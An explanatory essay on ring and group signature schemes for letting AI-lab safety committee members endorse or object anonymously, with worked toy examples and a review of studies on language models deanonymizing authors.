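Designers can divide the manager's job between an issuer, who admits members, and a separate opener. Chator and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Bellare, Shi and Zhang that does this. It also requires the opener to prove each result, so that an opener can't blame Ben for something Alice signed. But if management is the issuer, it could still enrol an invented employee and use that membership to endorse its own AI model. Opening the signature would then identify only the invented employee.

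The issuer can also refuse to admit a likely critic. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Sun, 2026) describes a scheme that loosens this control by letting existing members admit guests. The scheme is meant for visitors to smart buildings, but an employee could use it to bring in an outside safety reviewer. Opening the guest's signature reveals the sponsor, who then has to answer for the guest. That risk might make staff reluctant to sponsor anyone outspoken.

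### Letting the signer choose the opener

Accountable ring signatures let the signer choose the ring freely but add an opener who can identify the signer. Xu and Yung's *Accountable Ring Signatures* (2004) relied on tamper-resistant smart cards to ensure that each signature contained the signer's true identity. In *Short Accountable Ring Signatures Based on DDH* (2015), Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues replaced this trust in hardware with a zero-knowledge proof.

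In their scheme, Alice picks a ring and an opener and encrypts her own public key to that opener. She then proves that the encrypted key is on the ring's list and that she knows its private key. Without this proof, she could encrypt Ben's public key or a meaningless number. An opener who decrypts the key must also publish a proof that anyone can check. The scheme guarantees that a signature can't open to two different people, even if all the members and the opener are dishonest.

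As in a plain ring, the other members don't have to agree. The signature's length grows only with the logarithm of the ring's size.

Alice chooses the opener, but readers decide whose opening key they accept. If she created the opening key herself, nobody else could identify her, and a company that wanted accountability would reject the signature. The company might accept only signatures that its own legal department can open, which would protect Alice no better than a group signature scheme run by management.

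A blockchain project has already applied accountable ring signatures to anonymous endorsements and warnings. In 2018 thieves stole a large amount of the cryptocurrency NEM from the exchange Coincheck, and volunteers marked the addresses that received it. Sato, Emura and colleagues (2020), in *An Anonymous Trust-Marking Scheme on Blockchain Systems*, note that thieves might retaliate against such volunteers if they could identify them. Their scheme lets approved people mark an address as trustworthy or untrustworthy under an accountable ring signature, and only an auditor chosen by the signer can identify them.

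Sato and colleagues rejected plain and linkable ring signatures because nobody could trace a person who vouched for an address that later proved dishonest. They also rejected group signatures, in which the manager can identify any signer and so "can become a big brother". A safety endorsement raises the same two concerns, although an AI developer has more ways to pressure an auditor than an unknown thief does.

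### A split opening key for a seven-person committee

One way to protect an opener from pressure is to split the role among several parties. Xu and Yung already did this with threshold encryption, which allows only a preset quorum to decrypt, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (Nardelli, De Sclavis and Iezzi, 2025) explains. Bootle and colleagues say their own definitions would be easy to extend to this case.

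Suppose an AI developer has a safety committee of seven, including Alice and Ben. Any member may sign a statement with an accountable ring signature that lists all seven public keys. The developer, a regulator and a staff representative hold shares of the opening key, and any two of them together can open a signature to identify the signer. One member signs an objection that a model's safeguards are insufficient.

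The three parties can split the key with a method published by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of ring signatures. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The opening key is the height of a line at position 0, and each party gets the height at another position. With the same small numbers as before (powers of 2 mod 23, exponents mod 11), let the opening key be 4 and the slope of the line 5:

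| Party | Position | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Regulator | 2 | 4 + 10 = 14, which is 3 mod 11 |
| Staff representative | 3 | 4 + 15 = 19, which is 8 mod 11 |

The public opening key is 2⁴ mod 23 = 16. Alice, who made the objection, has the public key 13. She picks a random number, 3, and encrypts her public key as a pair. The first part is 2³ = 8, and the second is 13 · 16³ mod 23 = 3. The factor 16³, which equals 2 mod 23, hides her key.

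If the developer and the regulator agree to open the signature, they proceed as follows:

1. The developer raises the first part of the pair to the power of its share: 8⁹ mod 23 = 9.
2. The regulator does the same: 8³ mod 23 = 6.
3. They combine the results into 9²/6 mod 23 = 2, which is the mask.
4. They divide the second part of the pair by the mask: 3/2 mod 23 = 13. This is Alice's public key.

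The combination works because 2·9 − 3 = 15, which equals the opening key, 4, modulo 11. Neither party shows the other its share, and no computer ever holds the key, so the next opening will also need two parties. If they had pooled their shares, each could then have opened every other signature alone.

The parties also have to create the shares without any of them learning the whole key. Each party can draw a random line and send every other party the line's height at that party's position. Each then adds up the heights for its own position to get its share. The sum of the three lines is another line, and nobody knows its height at 0, which is the key.

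**If one party is corrupt,** it can't identify Alice on its own. The developer's share of 9 fits every possible opening key equally well, since for each key exactly one line has height 9 at position 1. The developer can't prevent an opening either, because the regulator and the staff representative can open the signature together. The other committee members have no shares, so each knows only what the public knows and that he or she didn't sign.

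A corrupt party can still take advantage of an honest one that has agreed to open a signature. If the regulator sends its 6 first, the developer can work out that Alice signed and then claim that its computer has failed, so the regulator learns nothing. Both parties should therefore record the decision to open a signature before either sends a number.

The developer could also try to blame someone else. If it sends 13 instead of 9, the calculation gives a mask of 9 and the public key 8, which belongs to Ben. To prevent this, each party has to prove that it computed its number from its real share.

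**If two parties are corrupt,** they can identify the signer of every statement the committee has ever signed with this opening key, and the third party has no way to notice. The developer and the staff representative are probably the most worrying pair, because the developer employs the representative and may have a say in who gets the role. The regulator and the representative could also identify Alice without the developer knowing, and some staff might see that as an advantage.

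Two corrupt parties can also refuse to open any signature, and the third can't open one with a single share. But even if all three are corrupt, they can't prove that Ben signed Alice's objection. Bootle and colleagues require that a dishonest opener can't frame an honest member, even with help from all the other members.

If each party independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single opener. These parties aren't independent, so the real benefit would be smaller. Requiring all three to agree would stop any pair from secretly identifying Alice, but any one party could then block an opening forever, perhaps just by losing its share.

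### Openers who need a report or a second approval

The split key stops one party from opening signatures alone, but it doesn't require anyone to report a signature before it is opened. Fraser and Quaglia add this requirement in *Report and Trace Ring Signatures*. Their signer encrypts her identity to the opener, then encrypts the result with a one-time key. She gives each potential reporter (in their model, the other ring members) an encrypted copy of the key that removes this outer layer.

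A member who considers a signature abusive reports it by decrypting the one-time key and passing it to the opener, who can then remove both layers of encryption and identify the signer. Anyone can check the opener's result. The reporter stays anonymous even afterwards, and the signer's other signatures stay anonymous too.

This would stop an opener from routinely looking up everyone on the seven-person committee. It would be less effective against a determined management that controlled the opener, because management would need only one member's cooperation, and the others might never learn who had helped. Fraser and Quaglia also describe a version that needs several reports. With a threshold of four, management would have to persuade a majority of the committee, but this version doesn't guarantee the reporters' anonymity.

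Libert and Joye work on a different restriction, which Sakai and colleagues proposed earlier. The opener can identify everyone who signed a statement, but only after a second authority, the "admitter", releases a key that works for that statement alone. After an accident, an inquiry could learn who endorsed the finding that turned out to be false, while endorsements of other findings stayed anonymous. The statements would need precise wording, though, because everyone who signed the same text would lose anonymity together.

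Libert and Joye argue that a split opening key is too slow when an authority has to open many signatures, because the parties who share it must cooperate on each one. Their example is identifying everyone who used a metro line during a certain period. A safety committee would rarely have enough signatures for this to matter, and its members may prefer an opening procedure that takes some effort.

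### A signer known to the group but not to the public

In *Linkable Democratic Group Signatures* (2006), Manulis, Sadeghi and Schwenk consider a committee that wants to know who signed without telling the public. They point out that ordinary ring and group signatures can't do this without a manager. In a democratic group signature, the members set up the group together, and every member receives the information needed to identify any signer. Outsiders can tell only that someone in the group signed.

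In this version each member also has a fixed pseudonym, so an outsider can tell which signatures came from the same person and can reply to that person without knowing their name. Manulis and colleagues give the example of a conference committee whose referees question a paper's authors. A safety committee could question a model's developers in the same way, and the developers would know whether two questions came from the same expert.

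The weakness is that one careless or disloyal member of the seven can reveal to management who signed everything. The membership is also fixed, because an outsider who knew that Carla had just joined could compare the old and new pseudonyms and work out which was hers. A committee that replaces members every year would face this problem each time.

A committee could also get much of the same result from a plain ring signature if Alice signed and then privately told her colleagues that she had. They would have to take her word for it unless she had used a variant that lets her prove it, but her word may be enough on a small committee. With a democratic group signature, her colleagues can identify her whether or not she tells them.

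### Withdrawing a key without naming its owner

A company may need to stop a key from producing new signatures, for instance because a thief has copied it or its owner has left. Doing so doesn't have to reveal who made the old signatures.

Direct anonymous attestation, which Brickell and colleagues developed for the security chips in computers, lets a chip perform the hardware attestation described earlier without revealing which chip it is. Each signature contains a number computed from the chip's private key. If somebody extracts and publishes that key, a reader can recompute the number and reject any signature made with the key, without needing the name of the chip's owner.

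If this were used for people, it would protect a committee from a stolen key, but anyone with the published key could also recognise the earlier signatures made with it. If they knew the key came from Alice's laptop, they would know those signatures were hers.

The method doesn't help if the key is still secret and its owner is misusing it. In Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID, a related system, a reader can instead put an abusive signature on a list, and each later signer has to prove that he or she didn't make it. The person who made it can then no longer sign, even if nobody knows who that is. Chator and colleagues report that in the published design, signature size and checking time grow in proportion to the length of the list, which would be a problem for millions of chips but not for a committee.

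An employer could also misuse this power by putting an unwelcome objection on the list, silencing its author without identifying her. A committee that adopted such a system would want somebody other than management to control the list.

Some group signature schemes can also handle members leaving. *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures* (Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues, 2016) defines security for groups whose members join and leave over time.

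Withdrawing a key is cruder in a ring. The company can delete Ben's key from its directory, but anyone with a copy can still include it in a ring. Readers who no longer trust his key have to reject every new signature whose ring includes it. They also need a reliable date for each signature to tell whether it came before the withdrawal.

| Scheme | Setup | Must the other members agree? | Who can identify the signer from the signature? | Can a key be withdrawn? |
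| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ring signature | Everyone has a public key | No | Nobody | Only if readers reject new rings that list it |
| Accountable ring signature | Public keys and an opening key | No | The opener the signer chose, or a quorum if several parties share the opening key | As for a plain ring |
| Report-and-trace ring signature | Public keys and an opening key | No | The opener, after a ring member reports the signature | As for a plain ring |
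| Group signature | An issuer enrols members | Yes, each member joins | The opener, or a quorum | Yes, in fully dynamic schemes |
| Group signature with message-dependent opening | A manager creates all the keys | Yes, each member accepts a key | The opener, once the admitter approves that statement | Not in Libert and Joye's scheme, where membership is fixed |
| Linkable democratic group signature | Members set up the group together | Yes, all take part | Every member, but no outsider | No, membership is fixed |
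| Direct anonymous attestation | An issuer certifies each chip | Yes, each chip enrols | Nobody, unless the private key leaks | Yes, once the private key is public |

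## Can colleagues work out who signed anyway?

A plain ring signature doesn't reveal the signer, but each non-signer can rule themselves out. In a ring of two, like the one Alice formed with the Responsible Scaling Officer, this is enough for the other member to identify the signer.

In a larger ring, the non-signers can combine what they know. Suppose the ring consists of twelve evaluators who test a developer's models for dangerous abilities. If eleven of them truthfully tell each other that they didn't sign, they have identified the twelfth. If seven who trust each other do the same, they can narrow the search to the other five.

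Asking the evaluators who signed only works if they all tell the truth. If a manager asks all twelve, the signer will presumably deny it too, and the manager won't know which denial is false. The manager learns more if the eleven honest evaluators can prove their denials, which depends on the signature scheme.

### Proving a denial or a claim

Most definitions of ring signatures leave open whether a non-signer can prove a denial, or whether a signer can later prove having signed, according to Park and Sealfon (2019), in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*. They define four properties that settle the matter one way or the other:

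| Property | Guarantee | Threat it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repudiable | Any non-signer can prove not having signed, but the signer can't | Somebody lists a colleague in the ring of a damaging statement |
| Unrepudiable | No member can prove not having signed | An employer demands proof of innocence from everyone |
| Claimable | The signer can later prove having signed | An impostor takes the credit when the signer wants to come forward |
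| Unclaimable | The signer can't prove having signed, even with all her records | Somebody forces the members to prove who signed |

In their repudiable scheme, each member has a private function that turns any statement into a random-looking number. Only the member can compute the number, but he or she can prove facts about it to others. A simplified version works like this:

1. Alice computes her number for the statement and puts it in the signature.
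2. She adds a proof that the number belongs to someone in the ring, without revealing whom.
3. To deny having signed, Ben proves that his own number for the statement is different.
4. Alice can't do the same, because she has only one number for this statement and it is the one in the signature.

The full scheme gives each member four such functions. Ben's proof also has to keep his own number secret. Otherwise, another member might use it to sign the same statement in a way that Ben couldn't repudiate.

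The claimable scheme is simpler and can be added to any ring signature. Alice makes the ring signature, then signs it with her ordinary signature. She seals the ordinary signature in a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, and attaches the commitment to the ring signature. She can open the commitment years later to prove that she signed. She can't frame Ben this way, because she can't make his ordinary signature. Her software derives the random numbers for the commitment from her private key, so she doesn't have to store them.

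Both properties weaken anonymity if an employer obtains the members' private keys. The employer could use Alice's key to open her envelope. In a repudiable scheme, an employer with all twelve keys could try to produce a denial for each member, and the attempt that failed would identify the signer. Park and Sealfon therefore define an unrepudiable scheme as one with anonymity against full key exposure, which the hand-worked ring of three has.

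In an unclaimable scheme, Alice can't prove she signed, even if she saves the random numbers she used and shows them later. Park and Sealfon achieve this by letting every other member of the ring, including in the ring of three, compute equally convincing random numbers for the same signature. Their scheme uses lattices, and its security proof doesn't have to treat a hash function as perfectly random.

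Any unclaimable scheme is also unrepudiable. If members who didn't sign could prove it, the signer could prove her authorship by showing that her own denial fails.

Unclaimability protects only a signer who doesn't plan to come forward. Alice could include the hash of a secret phrase in her statement and reveal the phrase later, and no signature scheme can prevent that.

### Twelve evaluators and nine denials

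Suppose the twelve evaluators use a repudiable scheme and one of them, Alice, signs an objection. Nine of her colleagues publish valid repudiations, which leaves Alice, Ben and Carla as possible signers. An outsider with no other information would have given each evaluator a 1 in 12 chance of being the signer, and now gives each of these three a 1 in 3 chance. Ben knows that he didn't sign, so he has only two candidates. If he publishes a repudiation too, Carla will know that Alice signed, and if Carla then publishes one, everyone will know.

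People will also start to treat silence as evidence. Suppose Carla has always refused to answer questions about loyalty, while Alice and Ben would each have published a repudiation with 90% probability if innocent. If all three stay silent, Bayes' rule puts the chance of having signed at about 48% each for Alice and Ben and about 5% for Carla. Ben, who is innocent, now has a strong reason to publish a repudiation.

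The twelve could agree in advance that nobody will publish a repudiation, so that silence would reveal nothing. But every member who didn't sign could gain by breaking the agreement, and each repudiation increases the suspicion on those who stay silent.

The formal anonymity guarantee doesn't cover this situation. In the guessing game for repudiable schemes, attackers can collect repudiations of other signatures, but not of the one whose signer they must guess. Lin and Wang's *Repudiable Ring Signature* describes an attack showing that Park and Sealfon's scheme doesn't meet even this definition. The paper rules out the attack by also forbidding requests for repudiations of any other signature on the same statement by the same ring. A committee using such a scheme would have to be careful about repudiating near-copies of a disputed signature.

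Lin and Wang also require that nobody can forge another member's repudiation. They imagine an employee who signs a risky plan anonymously so that his boss can't make him a scapegoat. If the plan succeeds, he forges denials for everyone else and collects the reward alone. If denials could be forged, an evaluator could do the same after endorsing a model, sharing the suspicion with eleven colleagues if it caused harm but taking sole credit if it proved safe.

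Lin and Wang's scheme also produces much smaller signatures for large rings, because its signatures and repudiations grow only with the logarithm of the ring's size. In Park and Sealfon's scheme, they grow with the square of the ring's size, so a ring of 200 needs nearly 280 times as much space as a ring of twelve.

### Clearing a colleague with a saved seed

The seed variant that Rivest and colleagues describe for their RSA scheme also lets the signer clear a non-signer. If Alice generates Carla's random string from a separate seed, she can publish that seed later to show that Carla didn't sign. If Alice generates all the non-signers' strings from a single seed, she can reveal it to prove that she signed.

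The signer can't use the trick to clear herself falsely, because her own string comes from running her RSA function backwards and so almost certainly has no matching seed. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore identify her by searching for the seeds and finding whose string has none.

Rivest and his colleagues offer a second version that keeps anonymity unconditional. Alice picks a random input for each non-signer, puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and uses the output as that person's string. The function must be able to produce every possible string, so Alice's own string has a matching input too, although she can't find it. An attacker who can reverse the function will therefore find an input for everyone and learn nothing about who signed.

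In both versions, Carla needs Alice's help, which Alice may have good reasons to refuse. Only the signer is likely to have Carla's seed, so Alice must publish it anonymously. Clearing Carla also leaves fewer people who could have signed. In a ring of three, Ben would then know that Alice signed, though in a ring of twelve there would still be eleven possible signers.

### Who benefits from provable denials?

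Park and Sealfon illustrate the case for repudiation with a fictional election, in which a candidate's opponent signs a confession to terrible crimes using a ring that includes the candidate. At an AI developer, somebody could sign "I falsified the results of the bioweapons tests" using a ring that includes Ben and Carla. The signature isn't evidence against Ben, since the signer didn't need his consent to include him. But some people will suspect him anyway, and with a plain ring signature he can't prove them wrong.

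If a model endorsed by "one of our twelve evaluators" caused a serious accident years later, the eleven who had not signed would all be under suspicion, including any who had privately thought the model unsafe. They would have good reason to want a way to clear themselves.

An employer that can get proof will be tempted to demand it. Under a repudiable scheme, a manager could tell all twelve evaluators to submit a repudiation, and only the signer would be unable to comply. Under an unrepudiable scheme, nobody could comply, so the manager would learn nothing from the demand.

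Provable denials would therefore remove most of the protection that made a ring attractive for objecting to a management decision. The other members also have less to lose from being listed as possible signers of a technical objection than of a false confession, especially if readers understand that anyone can list them. Endorsements are harder to decide, because the non-signers may later need to show a court or regulator, rather than their manager, that they did not sign.

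Letting signers claim their signatures later creates a similar conflict. Park and Sealfon give the example of an employee who anonymously exposes unethical practices and wants to come forward after her company has reformed. She might also need to show that she opposed those practices if prosecutors later charge the people involved. But if she can prove she was the signer, somebody with power over her might force her to.

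### Facts, access and logs

No signature scheme can hide clues to the signer's identity in the statement itself. Suppose someone signs an objection that a particular safety test ran with the wrong settings. The company's records may show that only four of the twelve evaluators in the ring opened the test logs that week. If the signer also quotes a remark from a meeting that only two of those four attended, the ring of twelve is in effect a ring of two, and the one who didn't sign knows who did.

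The details that let others check an objection also narrow down who wrote it. Adding people to the ring doesn't help if they never had access to the facts.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can use the same kind of evidence. It used interviews about scientists' use of AI, 125 of which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The researchers gave an AI agent with web search the interviews of 33 scientists who discussed their past research. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. An earlier study had matched such descriptions of past research to published papers.

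A company also has records of activity on its computers and networks. An anonymiser hides only the route the message took. It doesn't remove a draft or a leftover seed from a work laptop, or erase a directory's record that somebody downloaded eleven colleagues' public keys an hour before the objection appeared.

Timing alone can be enough for colleagues to work out who signed. If the objection arrived while nine of the twelve possible signers were on stage at a conference, most people will suspect the other three.

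### Can a language model recognise the writing?

Colleagues can recognise each other's favourite phrases. Language models can now do the same, given enough of a person's writing.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on private documents. The test used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. The reviews' text and authorship were never public. Each model saw one review at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of possible authors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

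A ring signature makes it easier to work out who signed, because it comes with a list of everyone who could have. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, far longer than a ring of twelve, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each review in a sample of 2,000 rose from 55% to 76%. The list omitted some reviewers, so the highest possible score was 84%.

Before the test, the researchers asked the model to rate its knowledge of each reviewer from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. Many evaluators at AI developers have published papers or blog posts, so a model may have learned a lot about them in training. A colleague who has published nothing is much safer from a model that relies only on what it learned in training.

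An employer has years of its employees' memos and messages, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's memory. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how much a prepared collection of writing helps. An agent built on the older GPT-4.1 listed 20 possible authors for a news article. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, and 78% of the time when it had a database of journalists and their earlier articles.

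But a ring is already a shortlist of possible signers, and choosing among close colleagues may be the harder part. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's author from five candidates in the same field, given only the title and abstract. The best model, the older Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the same kind of task, which is worse than guessing and makes them a doubtful standard of comparison.

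When Gloire and Mitra chose candidates whose research was more alike, the model did no better than chance. Its shortlist averaged 2.8 of the five names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for picking that many names at random. Twelve people who work on the same evaluations might be similarly hard to tell apart by topic. But their full memos would give a model more text than an abstract does, and current models are much stronger.

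None of these experiments used internal safety memos, but together they suggest that a good model would probably recognise several paragraphs written by an evaluator who has published a lot. For someone with no public writing, the risk depends mostly on whether the employer uses its own archive.

### When the model names the wrong colleague

A wrong guess can harm someone who didn't sign. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. She then gave it messages by a friend who had published very little. The model named Piper and another member of the same chat channel, both close friends of the real author. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits.

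The same could happen in a ring. If Alice has published nothing and Ben writes a popular blog, a model might attribute Alice's objection to Ben. He could prove that he didn't sign if the scheme were repudiable, but otherwise he could only deny it.

A careful investigator could avoid many of these mistakes by checking the model's stated confidence and asking it more than once. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. When Desai and colleagues ran the model five times on a set of Reddit comments, it gave the same name every time for only a third of them. A manager who skips these checks could easily blame the wrong person.

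The reasons a model gives may not help either. Piper found that the explanations were often nonsensical even when the name was right. Desai and colleagues had another model check the factual claims in such explanations for 2,000 of the ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But true facts about a person don't prove that the person wrote the text.

### Rewriting and standard wording

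A signer can try to disguise her writing style by asking a language model to rewrite her statement. Desai et al. tested this on several kinds of text, including 398 private reviews that colleagues had volunteered. On these reviews, rewriting reduced the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in identifying the writer from about 41% to about 15%. Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted method, in which their agent explains which features gave the author away and then uses this explanation to guide the rewriting.

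Rewriting can't remove facts that point to a small number of people, and it may create new evidence. If Alice uses her employer's AI tool, the employer may have a copy of her original draft. She could also misjudge her risk if she asks a tool on her own account who wrote the text, because the tool may have access to her account details. In an early run of Desai and colleagues' experiment, the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account owner's email address when it attributed a text the owner had written.

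Shorter statements are harder to trace to their writers. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000 words. If the committee agrees on standard wording for endorsements, such as "I have read the full report and agree with claim 3," any of the twelve evaluators could sign it without revealing their writing style to a language model. An objection can rarely be so short, because its readers need to know what went wrong.

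## What does an anonymous endorsement prove, and how can endorsements be counted?

If the signer stays anonymous, recipients of the endorsement still have to decide how much weight to give it. They can be sure only that at least one member of the ring signed.

### One signer among two hundred

Suppose a ring consists of 200 Anthropic employees who have read a full Risk Report, and the model is unsafe. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of endorsing it anyway, perhaps out of carelessness or loyalty, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

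The chance that a safe model attracts an endorsement can't exceed 100%, so an endorsement is at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15, times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should put it at no more than 54% after seeing an endorsement.

Smaller rings do much better under the same assumptions:

| Members of the ring | Chance that at least one endorses an unsafe model | Most that one endorsement can favour "safe" |
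| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 3 | 3% | 34 to 1 |
| 12 | 11% | 8.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.15 to 1 |

A ring signature with only one person in the ring is equivalent to an ordinary signature. Each person added to the ring makes the signer harder to identify, but also gives the company another person who might agree to sign.

Publishing the signer's name doesn't fix this by itself. If a company asks 200 people and names the one who agrees, the odds are the same as for the ring of 200, although the public can consider that person's record. The 100 to 1 in the first row applies only if the company chose the reviewer before knowing their answer.

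An endorsement is also stronger evidence when readers are more careful. If each reader had only a 0.1% chance of endorsing an unsafe model, the chance of it getting at least one endorsement would fall to 18%. A safe model could then be up to 5.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to get at least one endorsement.

The same arithmetic weakens an objection that gives no reasons. If each of 200 readers has a 1% chance of objecting to a safe model, about 87% of safe models will draw at least one objection. An unsafe model is therefore at most 1.15 times as likely as a safe one to draw at least one. This problem is much smaller for an objection that the Board can check itself, such as one about a test's settings.

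Silence from a large ring could be more informative than a single signature. If each of 200 readers had even a 5% chance of objecting to an unsafe model, all of them would stay silent only about once in 28,500 cases. This calculation assumes the readers decide independently, but a shared fear of management could easily keep all of them quiet.

### When the readers aren't independent

The 200 readers work for the same company and read the same report, so they will often make the same mistakes. Suppose they always do. Each still endorses an unsafe model 1% of the time, but they all do so in the same cases. The first endorsement could then favour "safe" by up to 100 to 1, and the other 199 would add no further evidence.

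In a less extreme case, one unsafe model in ten comes with heavy pressure to launch, which gives every reader a 10% chance of endorsing it, and nobody endorses an unsafe model without that pressure. Each reader's average chance of endorsing an unsafe model is still 1%, but at least one endorsement appears for only about 10% of unsafe models, so the limit is 10 to 1. Shared mistakes can therefore make a single endorsement stronger evidence than a calculation that assumes independent mistakes suggests, and many endorsements weaker evidence.

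Differences between readers have the opposite effect. If two of the 200 would endorse anything and the other 198 would never endorse an unsafe model, the average chance of endorsing one is again 1%, but an endorsement is certain and so proves nothing. An outsider usually can't tell which situation applies. Treating a single endorsement from a large ring as weak evidence would be sensible, since one compliant member is enough to produce it.

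### How many endorsements are enough?

Several endorsements are much better than one if they come from different people. With 200 independent readers and a 1% chance each, the figures are:

| Endorsers | Chance of at least this many if the model is unsafe | Most that this can favour "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 32% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 19 to 1 |
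| 10 | 0.004% | 25,000 to 1 |

The last row overstates the evidence. If there is even a 1% chance that an unsafe model's report has a flaw that misleads most of its readers, at least 1% of unsafe models will get ten or more endorsements. The evidence for safety then can't exceed 100 to 1, however many people sign.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the number is a minimum or a full count. Suppose each of 200 readers has a 30% chance of endorsing a safe model. A safe model would get about 60 endorsements and an unsafe one about two. Proof that "at least ten" readers endorsed the model would be strong evidence of safety. But if all 200 were asked and exactly ten signed, that result would be much more likely for an unsafe model than for a safe one. A company that announces ten endorsements should also disclose how many people it asked.

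Ten plain ring signatures don't establish even the minimum, because one person could have made all ten.

### A tag for each key

Liu, Wei and Wong proposed a remedy, the linkable ring signature, in *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups* (2004). The signer attaches a tag computed from her private key. The tag is the same each time she signs with the same ring, but nobody can feasibly compute it from her public key.

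The earlier ring of Ben, Alice and Carla needs only a small change. Alice's private key is 7 and her public key is 13. The number 5 again stands for the endorsement.

1. Her software hashes the list of public keys to get a second base. Suppose this is 12.
2. She raises it to the power of her private key: 12⁷ mod 23 = 16. This is her tag.
3. She goes round the ring as before, but now computes two numbers at each place: R = 2ˢ · yᵉ mod 23 and R′ = 12ˢ · 16ᵉ mod 23. The next challenge is (5 + R + R′) mod 11.
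4. She uses the nonce 6 at her own place and makes up the responses 2 for Carla and 9 for Ben. Her own challenge comes out as 8, and her private key gives the response 6 − 7·8, which is 5 mod 11.

She publishes the tag, Ben's challenge and the three responses. A reader checks them by going round once:

| Member | Challenge | Response | R | R′ | Next challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
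| Ben | 6 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| Alice | 8 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| Carla | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The ring closes. Alice couldn't have used a made-up tag, because her single response has to produce the right values of both R and R′. It can do so only if the tag contains the same exponent as her public key. Ben's tag would have been 12³ mod 23 = 3, and Carla's 12⁵ mod 23 = 18.

Anthropic could use linkable ring signatures to prove a count of endorsements without keeping a list of names. If the Board receives thirty valid signatures from the same ring of 200, it checks that all thirty tags are different. With the Monero-style software that Chator and colleagues measured, this would take roughly a second and about 390 kilobytes. The check proves that thirty different keys signed, so the directory must list only one key per person for the result to be a count of people.

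In the original scheme, everyone has to use exactly the same list, because the second base depends on it. If Alice signed again with one colleague left out, she would get a new base and a new tag, and the Board would count her twice. Later schemes avoid this by computing the base from a label for the question, such as "August 2026 Risk Report, claim 3".

A label also limits how much the tags reveal. If twelve evaluators kept using the original scheme with the same list for years, everything Alice signed would carry the same tag. Suppose only four of the twelve had access to the facts in one of her objections, and only four had access to the facts in another. Anyone who saw the matching tags could tell that the same person wrote both, and so must have had access to both sets of facts. If access is otherwise random, on average less than one other evaluator would have had both. With a new label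 for each question, nobody could link the two objections by their tags.

### What a surrendered key reveals

The tag has a serious weakness. An employer that obtains Alice's private key can compute 12⁷ mod 23, find the tag 16 on an old objection and know that she signed it. It can do the same for every tagged signature she has made with that key. The plain ring of three doesn't have this weakness.

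The employer may not need to see a private key to identify the signer. Ben can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that his tag for this ring is 3 without revealing his private key, while Alice can't produce a tag that differs from the one on the objection. Linkable ring signatures of this kind in effect let non-signers repudiate a signature and signers claim it, so they create the same opportunities for coercion as Park and Sealfon's schemes.

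Anthropic's readers could reduce the danger by creating new keys for each Risk Report and destroying the old ones after the count, since a destroyed key can't leak. But nobody can prove that they deleted every copy of a key, and a backup of a company laptop may contain one. The employer could also demand the proofs before the keys are destroyed.

### Exposing someone who signs twice

*Traceable Ring Signature* (Fujisaki and Suzuki, 2007) describes a scheme that lets anyone identify a member who signs two different statements on the same issue. A member who signs only one statement stays anonymous. If they sign it again, anyone can see that the second signature is a duplicate, but not whose it is.

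Their method uses the fact that two different straight lines cross at most once. Give Ben position 1, Alice position 2 and Carla position 3. Alice's line has to pass through her private key, 7, at her own position. The statement fixes the line's height at position 0. Suppose that "the model is safe" gives a height of 1 there, and "the model is unsafe" gives 5:

| Statement | Height at 0 | Ben | Alice | Carla |
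| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The model is safe" | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| "The model is unsafe" | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Readers see powers of a base, as with the tag, instead of the heights themselves, which would reveal Alice's private key. With the base 12, the first signature gives the numbers 13, 16 and 2, and the second gives 9, 16 and 8. Only Alice's number matches, so she signed both. If she signs the same statement twice, the lines are identical and all three numbers match, so readers can't tell from them whose line it is. Each signature also includes a proof that the line passes through some member's genuine private key at that member's position.

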